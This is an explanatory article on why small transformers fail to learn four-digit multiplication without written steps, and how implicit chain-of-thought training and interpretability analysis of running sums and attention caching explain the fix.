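# Why transformers fail at multi-digit multiplication: the reverse-engineered cause and the training fix

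## What multiplying two four-digit numbers asks of a transformer

Multi-digit multiplication is a common test for neural networks because researchers can easily generate millions of problems, check every answer exactly and write out the full procedure for solving them. Transformers, the neural networks behind today's large language models, have long been unreliable at this task when they must give the product without writing any intermediate steps. In September 2025 Bai, Pres and colleagues published *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, a study of a two-layer transformer small enough to analyze in detail. It starts from random weights and is trained only to multiply four-digit numbers. When trained on problems and answers alone, it gets every digit right on about 1% of new problems. If the training text at first includes worked steps, which the researchers then gradually remove,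 the same network gets 100% right, even though by the end it also receives only the problem and outputs only the answer.

So the network is large enough to multiply correctly with some setting of its weights, but ordinary training does not find that setting. Bai, Pres and colleagues argue that this is because most digits of a product depend on nearly all the digits of both factors through a running sum that appears nowhere in the text, and ordinary training does not lead the network to compute this sum. Their paper was still a preprint in June 2026, going by the publication list of its last author, Andrew Lee.

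Commercial models now get many products of four-digit numbers right, often by using tools or written reasoning. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) notes that production models often pass larger calculations to a tool, and *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (Ben Slama and Armetta, 2026) reports that this often succeeds every time on simple tasks. But when Google researchers tested addition in *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code still made errors because it skipped the tool or miscopied its result. Written reasoning also helps. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) tested Gemini 3 on 44 kinds of number task, including multiplication. Between the lowest and highest thinking settings, accuracy on the longer numbers rose from 63.4% to 85.0%, while token use rose about 21-fold. Even the lowest setting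 produced about 169 tokens of visible output per request, so it doesn't cleanly test direct answering. In the June 2026 update of *LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal online check, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got 35 out of 35 products right, including 1,234 × 5,678, but it is unclear whether they used tools or hidden reasoning. Without either aid, at least some small models still often fail. When Bolton and colleagues had small open models complete a bare expression, Qwen3.5-2B got only 26.5% of three-digit by three-digit products right.

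### The parts of the network

A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, the pieces that software cuts the text into beforehand. Commercial models often merge several digits into one token. According to Bie and colleagues, GPT-5's software cuts a number into groups of three digits from the left, so 8331 becomes 833 and 1. The small network instead treats every digit as a separate token. Each problem consists of four digits, a multiplication sign, four more digits and a few separator symbols, followed by the eight digits of the answer.

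At each position in the row, the network holds a hidden state, a list of numbers that initially encodes the token and its place in the sequence. Each layer revises these lists in turn. Within a layer, attention heads move information between positions. A head assigns weights only to its own position and earlier ones, then adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the hidden state. The small network has four heads in each layer. After the heads, the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms each hidden state separately. It can perform operations that a weighted average can't, such as discarding everything except a last digit.

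The network uses the final hidden state at each position to compute a probability for each possible next token. The next-token loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual next token, so it is close to zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps in the direction that lowers the loss. When the training text contains only problems and answers, the loss does not directly measure whether the network computes carries or other intermediate quantities. The network has to learn to compute them because doing so helps it predict the answer's digits.

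Bai, Pres and colleagues write all numbers with the units digit first, so 8331 × 5015 = 41,779,965 appears as 1338, 5105 and 56997714. Carries run from the units upward, so this order lets the network start at the easy end of the answer and use those digits when computing the rest. The reversal is nearly enough by itself for addition, where Ni's survey reports near-perfect accuracy for networks trained from scratch in this order. The 1% network also used this order for multiplication but still failed, and the column arithmetic begins to show why.

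### The arithmetic, column by column

Call the digits of the first number a_3 a_2 a_1 a_0 and those of the second b_3 b_2 b_1 b_0, with index 0 for the units. A partial product is the product of one digit from each number, a_i·b_j. It counts in units of 10^(i+j), so it belongs in column i + j. Adding up everything that belongs in column k gives the column sum:

s_k = the sum of a_i·b_j over all pairs with i + j = k

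Multiplying two four-digit numbers produces 16 partial products. Columns 0 to 6 contain 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1 of them, respectively, and column 7 receives only a carry.

Write r_k for the carry that column k passes on to column k + 1. The running sum of a column is its column sum plus the carry that comes in from below:

ĉ_k = s_k + r_(k−1), with no carry into column 0

The last digit of the running sum is the answer digit c_k. What remains after removing that digit is the next carry. In symbols, with ⌊ ⌋ for rounding down to a whole number:

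c_k = ĉ_k mod 10 and r_k = ⌊ĉ_k / 10⌋

Schoolchildren usually learn a different layout, in which they write one row for each digit of the second number and then add the rows. Both layouts give the same product, but the column version has the advantage that each answer digit comes from a single number, ĉ_k. For 8331 × 5015, the column version runs as follows.

| Column k | Partial products | s_k | Carry in | ĉ_k | c_k |
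|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1·5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 1·1 + 3·5 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 6 |
| 2 | 1·0 + 3·1 + 3·5 | 18 | 1 | 19 | 9 |
| 3 | 1·5 + 3·0 + 3·1 + 8·5 | 48 | 1 | 49 | 9 |
| 4 | 3·5 + 3·0 + 8·1 | 23 | 4 | 27 | 7 |
| 5 | 3·5 + 8·0 | 15 | 2 | 17 | 7 |
| 6 | 8·5 | 40 | 1 | 41 | 1 |
| 7 | none | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The last column, from the bottom up, reads 41779965.

The zero in 5015 makes four of the 16 partial products zero, so this problem is slightly easier than one without zeros. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) bases a rough measure of difficulty on the same observation. The measure is the total number of digits in the two factors times the number of nonzero digits, which gives 56 for 8331 × 5015 and 64 for a four-digit problem without zeros. Across Gemini, Qwen, OpenAI and xAI models, accuracy falls steeply as this number grows and is often near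 zero above 100.

Running sums are largest when every digit is 9. For 9999 × 9999 they are 81, 170, 260, 350, 278, 189, 99 and 9, so no running sum in a four-digit problem exceeds 350. That maximum occurs in column 3 and produces a carry of 35. When adding two numbers, by contrast, a column comes to at most 19, so the carry is 0 or 1.

### How many digits each answer digit depends on

The running sum ĉ_k includes the carry from column k − 1, whose own running sum includes the carry from the column below it, and so on down to the units. Every partial product a_i·b_j with i + j ≤ k therefore contributes to c_k. There is 1 such product for c_0, 3 for c_1, 6 for c_2, 10 for c_3, 13 for c_4, 15 for c_5, and all 16 for c_6 and c_7. The digit c_0 depends on two of the factors' eight digits, c_1 on four, c_2 on six, and every digit from c_3 onward on all eight.

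The input digits farthest from an output digit usually have little effect on it, but they can change it. For example, 3333 × 3000 is 9,999,000, while 3334 × 3000 is 10,002,000, so changing only the units digit of the first number changes c_7, the leftmost digit of the answer, from 0 to 1. Machine-learning researchers call this a long-range dependency, meaning that an output needs information from many input positions, some of them far away in the sequence.

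The network can also use the answer digits already in the sequence. For addition, these digits are enough to keep the problem local. Suppose two digits in a column add up to 12 and the answer shows a 2 or a 3 there. The written digit is smaller than 12, so the column must have passed on a carry, and the network doesn't need to check lower-order columns. In multiplication, the written digit reveals much less about the carry. After column 3 of the example, the text shows a 9 but not the carry of 4 that column 4 requires. This is arguably a fault of the format more than of multiplication, since a layout with the carries written out would include the 4.

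Still, the digits already written help with the top digits of the answer. In the example, c_7 can be worked out from c_6 and four digits of the factors (the thousands and hundreds digits of each). The top partial product is 8·5 = 40 and the network has already written c_6 = 1, so the carry into column 6 must end in 1. Column 5 has a column sum of 15, and the carry into it can never be more than 27, so the carry out of it lies between 1 and 4. Only 1 fits, so the running sum in column 6 is 41 and c_7 is 4. The same reasoning gives c_6 from c_5 and six digits of the factors. The middle digits, c_3, c_4 and c_5, are the most demanding. The written digits bring no such saving there, because the calculation runs through column 3, whose partial products involve all eight digits of the factors.

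### The running sum in a single step

A person works out carries one at a time, each from the last. A two-layer network has too few layers to do that internally. A second-layer head can read what the first layer computed at earlier positions, but a first-layer head cannot read the second layer's output. The network could therefore pass a carry along about twice, while the column procedure may need to pass it seven times. Writing the digits out does not solve this, because the network writes only the last digit of each running sum. It needs another way to compute ĉ_k.

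There is one, and it follows from simple bookkeeping. Take all the partial products that belong in columns 0 to k and add them up at their full value, each multiplied by 10^(i+j). Carrying never changes this total. It only moves tens from one column to the next. By the time the procedure has reached column k, the total consists of the running sum ĉ_k, which counts in units of 10^k, and the answer digits already written below it:

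sum of a_i·b_j·10^(i+j) over i + j ≤ k = ĉ_k·10^k + (the number formed by c_(k−1) … c_0)

The number in brackets has k digits, so it is less than 10^k. After dividing both sides by 10^k, the right-hand side is ĉ_k plus a fraction smaller than 1. Rounding down removes the fraction:

ĉ_k = ⌊ sum of a_i·b_j·10^(i+j−k) over i + j ≤ k ⌋

In column 3 of the example, the sum is 48 + 1.8 + 0.16 + 0.005 = 49.965. Rounding down gives 49, which matches the table. The digits after the decimal point, 965, are the three answer digits already written.

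The formula contains no chain of carries. The running sum is always within 1 of a weighted sum of partial products, in which the column itself has weight 1, the next lower column 1/10, the one below that 1/100, and so on. Attention heads are suited to computing this kind of weighted sum if the partial products are already available. The MLP can then round down and keep the last digit. A shallow network therefore need not imitate the method taught in school, though this does not prove that any given network multiplies this way.

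The weights also limit how much each lower column can add to column 4. Column 3 can add at most 32.4, column 2 at most 2.43, column 1 at most 0.162, and the units at most 0.0081. A network that ignored the two lowest columns would get ĉ_4 right in most problems and be off by 1 in the rest. But a running sum of 278 instead of 279 gives an 8 where the answer has a 9, and one wrong digit makes the whole product wrong. An estimate accurate only to within about ten is almost useless for choosing the last digit, even though that error is small on a scale that runs to 350.

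Large models have a similar rounding problem in addition. Bie and colleagues found that most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes on long sums were false or missing carries next to a column that came to exactly 9 or 10, where the decision is closest. Bolton and colleagues looked for the same pattern in multiplication. They computed the weighted sum of the lower columns before rounding, which they call the carry potential, and tested whether errors cluster where it is close to a whole number. For two-digit products in Qwen3.5-2B they do not, and a curve based on that idea fitted the errors worse than a flat line would. Accuracy did fall as more columns produced a carry. They think the curve probably fitted poorly because multiplication errors can arise in forming the partial products as well as in adding them. That seems right to me, though the models they tested were small and had learned arithmetic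 incidentally from general text, unlike a network trained only on four-digit products.

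## Training with reasoning steps that are gradually removed, and training without them

Writing out intermediate steps before the answer, called chain of thought, slows a model down because it produces text one token at a time. Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023) measured this slowdown in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, using GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model that OpenAI released in 2019. After training on worked examples of long multiplication, the model got 100% of four-digit multiplication problems right, but it ran at 17% of the speed of a version trained to answer directly, which got 29% right.

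Written reasoning steps show a model how to get from a problem to its answer during training, and later let it write down intermediate results when solving new problems. Implicit chain-of-thought (ICoT) training uses the steps to teach the model but gradually removes them, so by the end the model has to hold any intermediate results in its hidden states.

The 2023 method uses three networks. A teacher learns to write out the steps. A student learns to produce the answer from the problem and one of the teacher's hidden states from each layer. An emulator learns to predict those hidden states from the problem alone, so the student no longer needs the teacher. The researchers then connect the emulator to the student and train the pair on the answers.

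They sampled the teacher's states along a diagonal, from the lowest layer at the start of the steps to the highest layer near the end. When they instead took every layer's state at the start, before the teacher had written anything, validation accuracy on four-digit numbers fell from 100% to 29.9%, about the same as GPT-2 Small with no steps. On test problems, the diagonal version of GPT-2 Small got 97% of four-digit products right but only 10% of five-digit ones. GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, got 96% on both.

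### Removing the steps from the training text

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, replaced this setup with a change to the training text. They first trained a single model to write the steps and the answer. They then continued training it while gradually removing the steps from the text, starting with the first token, until none remained.

Write x for the problem, z_1 … z_m for the tokens of the steps and y for the answer. Training starts with the usual next-token loss, added up over the steps and the answer:

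loss = −log P(z_1 … z_m, y | x)

Once the first s tokens of the steps have gone, the loss becomes

loss = −log P(z_(s+1) … z_m, y | x)

The missing tokens are now in neither the model's input nor its prediction targets. When s reaches m, the loss is just −log P(y | x), the same as in standard training on problems and answers. From then on, ICoT differs from standard training only in the weights the model starts with.

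With the units digit first, 12 × 34 becomes 21 × 43, the steps are 84 + 063 (for 48 and 360), and the answer is 804 (for 408). After the first removal, the steps are 4 + 063, so the model has to write the 4 of 48 without first writing the 8. After six removals, only the problem and answer remain.

The number of missing tokens grows with the number t of training steps taken so far:

s(t) = ⌊Δ · t / T⌋

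Here T is the number of training steps in an epoch, and Δ is the number of tokens removed per epoch. An epoch is one pass through the data. For multiplication, Deng, Choi and Shieber set Δ to 8. With 808,000 training problems in batches of 32, an epoch has 25,250 steps, so another token is removed about every 3,160 steps.

Every removal raises the loss abruptly, because the model has not yet trained on the shorter text. To soften the change, the researchers add a small random offset o to s(t), with probability proportional to e^(−4o). The offset is zero about 98% of the time, and otherwise the model already trains with one or more extra tokens missing.

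They also reset the optimizer, AdamW, at each removal. AdamW scales the change to each weight using a running average of that weight's recent squared gradients, and after a removal this average was computed from a loss that no longer applies.

To test these choices, they trained GPT-2 Small on seven-digit numbers and changed one at a time. Even with the full method, accuracy dropped to zero at one point before it recovered. Without the random offset, accuracy dropped to zero after about 50 tokens were removed and did not recover. Without the optimizer reset, it collapsed permanently at around 100 tokens. Training also failed when they removed 16 tokens per epoch instead of 8, or removed tokens from the end of the steps.

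Deng, Choi and Shieber suspect that it matters which end the steps are removed from because this determines where the model can compute the missing steps. The first steps depend only on the problem, so the model can compute them across all the positions where it reads the problem, and the later steps are still written out. The last steps depend on earlier ones, so if they are removed first, the model has to compute them in the few positions between the remaining steps and the answer. This explanation fits how transformers pass information forward, but it is a conjecture about one failed variant.

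This was a large advance for models that answer directly. GPT-2 Small got 100% of four-digit products right, compared with 29% when trained only on problems and answers. Its accuracy rose from 1% to 95% on five-digit products, from 0% to 95% on seven-digit products, and from 0% to 99% on nine-digit products. At eleven digits it still had to write some of the steps, but it got over 70% right and was four times as fast as when it wrote them all. The exact layout of the steps seems to matter little, since the model still reached 95% on nine-digit numbers when the researchers arranged the additions as a binary tree.

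The method was also unstable. In two nine-digit runs that differed only in their random seed, one model eventually solved the task and the other failed once all the steps were removed. A single failed run is therefore weak evidence that a model can't learn this way. The seven-digit comparison needs the same caution because it has only one training curve per variant.

*Learning through Internalization* (2026) gives a better idea of reliability because it uses 30 seeds for each configuration. Its task is to simulate semiautomata, simple machines whose state changes with each input symbol. Removing steps from the left could succeed even in single-layer transformers. With the number of weights held roughly constant, widening the network helped more than deepening it, and 25-layer networks did not do well. On inputs unlike the training data, networks trained to work without their steps succeeded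 much less often than networks that kept writing them.

In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied ICoT theoretically using parity, where a network has to tell whether the number of 1s among k particular bits of an n-bit input is odd or even. Written steps reduce the number of examples that transformers need for this from exponential to polynomial in n. Huang and colleagues prove that a version of ICoT keeps this reduction after the steps are removed, using log₂ k layers and log₂ k stages of removal, or three of each for 8 relevant bits. The proof covers only their own removal schedule and doesn't extend to multiplication, but it shows that steps can make a task learnable even if the final network never writes them.

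### The two-layer experiment

Bai, Pres and colleagues used the 2024 procedure on a much smaller network. They chose two layers with four heads each because this was the simplest design in which ICoT succeeded and standard training failed. They started from random weights so that nothing learned from other text could affect the outcome. Their training set had 80,800 problems, a tenth of the number in the two earlier papers, with another 1,000 each for validation and testing. The training set covers about one in a thousand of the 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, so a network can't do well on the test by remembering answers.

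The network that reached 100% accuracy was trained with ICoT, which removed 8 tokens of the reasoning steps per epoch, and its losses levelled off after 13 epochs. The network that reached 1% had the same design, training problems, learning rate and other settings, but was trained without the steps. Its accuracy had stopped rising by 13 epochs and was no higher after 60. A network with 12 layers and eight heads also reached only 1%. Bai, Pres and colleagues call training without the steps "standard fine-tuning", although their networks were not pretrained.

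The failing network also got only about 1% of its own training problems right, even though it had trained on them dozens of times, so it failed to fit the training data. More varied data would have been the obvious remedy if it had instead memorized those problems and failed on new ones.

The model's accuracy is much higher when measured by digit, at about 81%, so an average product has one or two wrong digits. Almost every product contains an error, usually among the middle digits. If errors were independent and equally likely in every position, about 18.5% of products would be correct (0.81 to the eighth power).

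### What the written steps contain

Bai, Pres and colleagues print the training text for 8331 × 5015, the example from the column table above. The steps follow the row layout taught in school, starting from the units digit of 5015, with the running total in brackets after the second and third rows. Two of the printed rows are each one digit short, so the example doesn't add up.

| Step | Value | Correct text, units first | As printed |
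|---|---|---|---|
| 8331 × 5 | 41,655 | 55614 | 5614 |
| 8331 × 10 | 83,310 | 013380 | 013380 |
| Row total | 124,965 | (569421) | (569421) |
| 8331 × 0, in the hundreds row | 0 | 0000000 | 0000000 |
| Row total | 124,965 | (5694210) | (5694210) |
| 8331 × 5000 | 41,655,000 | 00055614 | 0005561 |

The first row lacks a 5 and the last row lacks its final 4. With plus signs between the rows, the corrected text is 55614+013380(569421)+0000000(5694210)+00055614.

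The corrected text has 46 tokens, the number Deng, Choi and Shieber report for four-digit problems, whereas the printed text has 44. This layout takes 3n² + n − 6 tokens for n-digit numbers, which also matches their counts of 74, 148 and 246 for five, seven and nine digits. The missing digits therefore look like a mistake in the printed example rather than in the training data.

If exactly eight tokens go between one epoch and the next, and leaving aside the random offset, the text between problem and answer shrinks like this:

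| Epoch | Steps still in the text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55614+013380(569421)+0000000(5694210)+00055614 |
| 2 | 3380(569421)+0000000(5694210)+00055614 |
| 3 | 421)+0000000(5694210)+00055614 |
| 4 | 0000(5694210)+00055614 |
| 5 | 4210)+00055614 |
| 6 | 055614 |
| 7 to 13 | none |

In the fourth epoch, the network has to write the total 124,965 even though the two rows that add up to it are no longer in the text, so it needs some internal substitute for them. From the seventh epoch on, it trains on the same text as the network that fails.

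The steps never include the running sum ĉ_k. The row totals in brackets may look similar, but they add up different things. Picture the 16 partial products as a square grid, with one row for each digit of the second number. Long multiplication works through the grid row by row. After two rows, the row total covers all eight products that involve b_0 or b_1. The running sum works through the grid diagonally and draws on every product with i + j ≤ k. So the second row total includes a_3·b_1, which belongs in column 4 and plays no part in ĉ_3. It leaves out a_0·b_3, which belongs in column 3 and does count toward ĉ_3. (Deng and colleagues use "partial product" for a whole row, so the term means something else in their papers.)

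In column 3 of the example, the running sum is 49, but the digits in the four rows of the written steps are 1, 3, 0 and 5, which add up to 9 with no carry. The other 40 was already carried into the next column, where it appears as the leading 4 of 41,655. That 4 is the carry r_3, which is missing from the answer digits, but nothing in the text marks it as a carry.

Other carries don't appear as a single digit. The carry of 2 out of column 4 is the sum of a 1 from computing the last row, 8331 × 5, and a 1 from adding the rows. Single-digit products may also not appear in the rows. In the first row, 8·5 = 40 is added to a carry of 1 to give the 41 at the front of 41,655.

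The steps therefore contain enough information to compute every ĉ_k, but a network that holds ĉ_k in its hidden states cannot have copied it from the training text. ICoT trains the network on a row-by-row procedure, which the network can reorganize once the rows are removed.

### How far the failure depends on the setup

Other networks have learned four-digit multiplication without intermediate steps, some of them quite well. In *GPT Can Solve Mathematical Problems Without a Calculator*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2023) trained the MathGLM models from random weights on 50 million arithmetic records. Some of these records contain steps, because the researchers broke long expressions into single operations. But each multiplication is one operation, and the model gives its product directly, as in 1234*7809=9636306.

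| Model, trained without steps inside the multiplication | Layers | Starting weights | Training examples | Four-digit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai, Pres and colleagues, small | 2 | random | 80,800 | 1% |
| Bai, Pres and colleagues, larger | 12 | random | 80,800 | 1% |
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | pretrained | 808,000 | 29% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 24 | pretrained | 808,000 | 76% |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 | pretrained | 808,000 | 34% |
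| MathGLM, 10 million weights | 15 | random | 50 million, mixed | 79.7% |
| MathGLM, 100 million weights | 35 | random | 50 million, mixed | 80.4% |
| MathGLM, 500 million weights | 40 | random | 50 million, mixed | 90.0% |
| MathGLM, 2 billion weights | 40 | random | 50 million, mixed | 94.9% |

Standard training failed almost completely at four-digit multiplication with a small training set and random starting weights, but it did better in other setups, so it doesn't rule out learning the task. It is hard to tell which difference between the setups is responsible.

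The 12-layer network scored 1% and GPT-2 Small scored 29%, although both have the same number of layers. GPT-2 Small had ten times as many multiplication problems and had already learned from ordinary text, and either difference could account for the gap. The length of training may also play a part. The 12-layer network trained for 60 epochs on 80,800 problems, which is as many problems as GPT-2 Small sees in six epochs on its larger set, and Deng, Choi and Shieber allowed up to 200 epochs or 24 hours per run.

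Model size alone does not explain these results. The smallest MathGLM got far more products right than GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million weights, more than ten times as many. GPT-2 Large did much worse than GPT-2 Medium on the same problems. Accuracy did rise with size among the MathGLM models, which were all trained on the same number of records, so size probably helps once the training data is good enough.

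Pretraining on ordinary text can't be necessary either, since MathGLM had none. The most likely explanation for MathGLM's lead is so far its data, which differs in more than quantity. It mixes multiplication with other operations and includes many shorter numbers, so easy products could prepare the model for harder ones. Yang and colleagues also introduced the longest numbers only after the model had done well on those of up to five digits. MathGLM leads even though it writes the leading digit first and so lacks the help of the reversed order.

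None of these papers directly tests whether more data alone is enough, which would mean training the two-layer network on 50 million problems and changing nothing else. But better-equipped models fail again when the numbers get longer. At five digits, the three GPT-2 models scored 1%, 2% and 1%, despite pretraining and 808,000 examples. The MathGLM models scored between 41.6% and 89.9%.

The 2025 experiment avoids most of these complications because it compares two small networks with the same design, trained on the same problems at the same learning rate. The only difference is that one of them saw written reasoning steps during roughly the first six epochs.

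## Where the successful model keeps partial products and running sums

Once ICoT training has removed the last written step, the successful network and the failing one train on identical text, so the difference between them must lie in their weights. To find it, Bai, Pres and colleagues changed single input digits and measured the effect on the output, fitted linear functions to the hidden states to test whether they contained the running sum ĉ_k, and traced which positions each attention head draws on. They conclude that the successful network stores pairs of digits at earlier positions and retrieves them when it predicts an answer digit, and that the failing network has no such mechanism. They describe the result as a partial reverse-engineering. The evidence shows where information sits in the network more clearly than what the network does with it.

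### Changing one digit of the input

In the swap test, Bai, Pres and colleagues ran a problem through the network, replaced one of the eight digits in the two factors with a random digit, and measured how much the logit for an answer digit c_k changed. The logit is the raw score the network gives that digit before converting scores into probabilities. They repeated the test 1,000 times for each of the 64 pairs of factor digit and answer digit.

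The arithmetic determines what a correct network should show. Here is what happens to the earlier example when a_2, the hundreds digit of the first number, goes from 3 to 4, and when a_0, its units digit, goes from 1 to 2.

| Problem | Answer, from c_0 to c_7 |
|---|---|
| 8331 × 5015 | 5 6 9 9 7 7 1 4 |
| 8431 × 5015 | 5 6 4 1 8 2 2 4 |
| 8332 × 5015 | 0 8 9 4 8 7 1 4 |

Changing a_2 can't affect c_0 or c_1, but here it alters five of the six digits above them. Changing a_0 can affect any digit of the answer, though it rarely affects the highest ones. For random four-digit numbers, a random change to a_0, the units digit of one factor, alters c_4 in about 85% of problems, c_5 in about 20%, c_6 in 2% and c_7 in 0.2%. A thousand samples therefore contain only about two in which a_0 changes c_7. The test is much more informative about the middle digits, where a missing dependence should be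 easy to see.

The successful network's logits followed the pattern that the arithmetic requires. In the failing network, the links from the early operand digits to the middle answer digits were missing. ("Early" here means early in the text, so these are the low-order digits.)

The swap test adds little to what the successful network's accuracy already implies, since a network that gets every product right has to respond to every digit that changes the product. The test is more useful for the failing network, because it suggests that the network doesn't use all the digits it needs, rather than using them all and combining them badly.

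The measurement leaves some room for doubt even there. The paper defines the effect as the original logit minus the new one. If the average keeps the signs, increases and decreases cancel, and a network that responds to a digit in the wrong way can look like one that ignores it. The paper also doesn't specify whether the earlier answer digits stayed fixed after a swap. If they did, the test measures only the direct effect of a_0 on c_4. If the network regenerated them, the result also includes the indirect effect through c_0 to c_3.

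### Reading the running sum from the hidden state

Every partial product up to column k contributes to ĉ_k, so a network that represents ĉ_k must have gathered digits from across the input. To check for it, Bai, Pres and colleagues used linear probes. A linear probe is a linear function fitted to a network's hidden states to test whether a quantity can be read from them. For each column they fitted one vector w_k so that

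w_k · h ≈ ĉ_k

where h is the hidden state at the position from which the network predicts c_k. They took h from the middle of the second layer, after the attention heads and before the MLP. By then the heads have brought in everything they are going to bring in, and the MLP has not yet had a chance to reduce the running sum to its last digit.

They fitted the probes by minimizing the squared error and report the mean absolute error for columns 2 to 6. It was much lower in the successful network than in the failing one. How much this shows depends on the size of the errors as well as on the gap between the networks, because a probe can come fairly close to ĉ_k without the network having computed it. For column 3 and random four-digit numbers, the arithmetic gives these benchmarks:

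| What the probe can read from the hidden state | Mean absolute error for ĉ_3 |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the problem, so it always gives the average | about 34 |
| The eight operand digits separately, but none of their products | about 12 |
| The tens of ĉ_3, but not its last digit | 2.5 |
| The weighted sum of partial products before rounding down | about 0.25 |
| ĉ_3 itself | 0 |

An error of 12 is surprisingly low for a state with no multiplication in it. The error can be this low because a sum approximates a product fairly well for digits from 0 to 9. The best approximation of a·b is 4.5a + 4.5b − 20.25, which gives 38.25 for 8·5 instead of 40. It does badly at the extremes, giving 60.75 for 9·9 instead of 81, but it accounts for 83% of the variance of the product of two random digits. A probe would therefore do much better on a network that had collected the right digits, even without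 multiplying them, than on one that had not collected them. Only an error well below 12 in column 3 shows that products have formed by this point.

The next two rows of the table matter more for whether the network can answer correctly. The digit c_3 depends only on the last digit of ĉ_3, but most of the variation in ĉ_3 is in its tens, so a probe can score well and still get the last digit wrong. The weighted sum from the column arithmetic is also always within 1 of ĉ_k. A probe that reads this sum and subtracts about a half, the average fractional part, will have an average error of only about 0.25, even before the network has done the hardest step, which is to determine whether a borderline carry occurs. An error of 0.25 therefore doesn't show that the exact carry is present, though the MLP that follows could still do the rounding.

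The failing network is a useful control. It has the same size and receives the same problems, so the successful network's lower probe error can't come just from fitting a probe to a large hidden state. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from gathering the digits and how much from multiplying and adding them. A linear probe can also miss information that a network stores nonlinearly, so the failing network's high probe error doesn't prove that ĉ_k is absent, but together with the wrong middle digits it makes this likely.

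### How the attention heads collect digit pairs

Bai, Pres and colleagues traced where the successful network gets its information by averaging its attention weights over 1,000 held-out problems. At each position from the first digit of the second number onward, each first-layer head attends mainly to two operand digits, a_i and b_j, and adds a mixture of their vectors to the hidden state at that position. They call this caching because the pair stays available there for the second layer. When the network predicts an answer digit, its second-layer heads attend to a small set of these positions and combine the stored pairs. These connections form a shallow tree, with branches from the answer position to the stored pairs and from each pair to its two digits.

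An attention head outputs a weighted mixture, so attending to a_i and b_j doesn't multiply them. The first-layer MLP, which comes next, could compute their product. A second-layer head could then add products from several positions to form the running sum. Otherwise, the second layer would receive only digits, and its MLP would have to do all the multiplication at once, after the point where the probe reads ĉ_k. A sufficiently low probe error would therefore support the caching account, because it would indicate that the multiplication happens in the first layer.

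The paper works through one answer digit, c_2, in detail. Computing c_2 requires the three products in column 2 and the carry from column 1. The network predicts c_2 from the position of c_1, the last token written, where heads 3 and 4 of the second layer retrieve the information it needs. Head 3 attends to the positions of b_0, b_2 and c_1, while head 4 attends to those of b_3, a separator symbol and c_0. The next table lists what the first layer has gathered at four of these six positions, with the values for 8331 × 5015.

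| Position | Digits gathered by first-layer heads | Partial products and their values | Column | Fetched by second-layer head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b_0 | a_2 and b_0 (heads 1 and 2) | a_2·b_0 = 15 | 2 | 3 |
| b_2 | a_1 and b_1 (head 1), a_0 and b_2 (head 2) | a_1·b_1 = 3, a_0·b_2 = 0 | 2 | 3 |
| b_3 | a_0 and b_1 | a_0·b_1 = 1 | 1 | 4 |
| c_0 | a_1 and b_0 (head 1), a_0 and b_1 (head 2) | a_1·b_0 = 15, a_0·b_1 = 1 | 1 | 4 |

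At the four positions in the table, one second-layer head (head 3) fetches the products from column 2, and the other (head 4) fetches those from column 1. The paper doesn't comment on this split, but it would suit the arithmetic. The formula for ĉ_2 gives column 2 a weight of 1 and column 1 a weight of 1/10, and separate heads let the network scale the two columns differently. In the example, the result is 18 + 16/10 = 19.6, which rounds down to 19 and gives the correct digit, 9.

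The order of the text also limits where the network can store each product. A head at b_2 can't attend to b_3, so the network can store products that involve b_3 only from b_3 onward. It continues storing products after it starts to answer, and the pairs at c_0 enter the hidden state only after it has written the first answer digit.

Some of this is interpretation. The product a_0·b_1 is available at both b_3 and c_0, but the sum must include it only once, so the network has to weight the two copies to count as one or disregard one of them. The attention map doesn't show which it does. A large attention weight shows where a head gets its input but not what part of that input it passes on, and an average over 1,000 problems can hide differences between them. Bai, Pres and colleagues read the tree off such maps by eye. They print the maps for every answer digit and state that the other trees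 can be reconstructed in the same way, but they spell out only the tree for c_2, an easier digit that the failing network also learns eventually. That network never learns c_3 to c_6, which depend on 10 to 16 products, compared with six for c_2.

### How the network could obtain each carry

The example is missing one product, a_0·b_0, which none of the listed positions provides. The carry into column 1 depends on this product, and the carry into column 2 depends on column 1. Bai, Pres and colleagues suggest that the network may reuse a_0 and b_0 from positions where it retrieved them for other products, or pick up a_0 through a small attention weight in head 3. They add that a_0·b_0 plays a relatively minor role in c_2. It adds at most 0.81 to the weighted sum, but a network that used only the other five products would get c_2 wrong in about 16% of problems, while the successful network gets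 all its test problems right.

The network could find the carry into column 2 more simply, from s_1 and the digit c_1, though nobody has tested whether it does. When the network predicts c_2, c_1 is already in the text, and it is the last digit of ĉ_1. The carry out of column 0 is at most 8, so ĉ_1 is one of the nine consecutive numbers from s_1 to s_1 + 8, and no two of them end in the same digit. In the example, s_1 is 16, so ĉ_1 is between 16 and 24. Because the written digit is 6, ĉ_1 must be 16, and the carry into column 2 is 1. This method doesn't need a_0·b_0, because c_1 already reflects its effect.

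On paper, the running sum ĉ_k gives both the answer digit and the next carry. In this network, later positions can't read the carry from ĉ_k, because ĉ_k forms only in the second layer and no head at a later position can read that layer's output. The network has to recompute each carry from the stored pairs. It can reuse only the last digit of the previous running sum, which it has already output as part of the answer.

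That digit makes the task a good deal easier. To predict c_k, the network needs the carry

r_(k−1) = (ĉ_(k−1) − c_(k−1)) / 10

and it knows c_(k−1). Numbers that end in a given digit are 10 apart, so an estimate of ĉ_(k−1) that is off by less than 5 is enough to identify it exactly.

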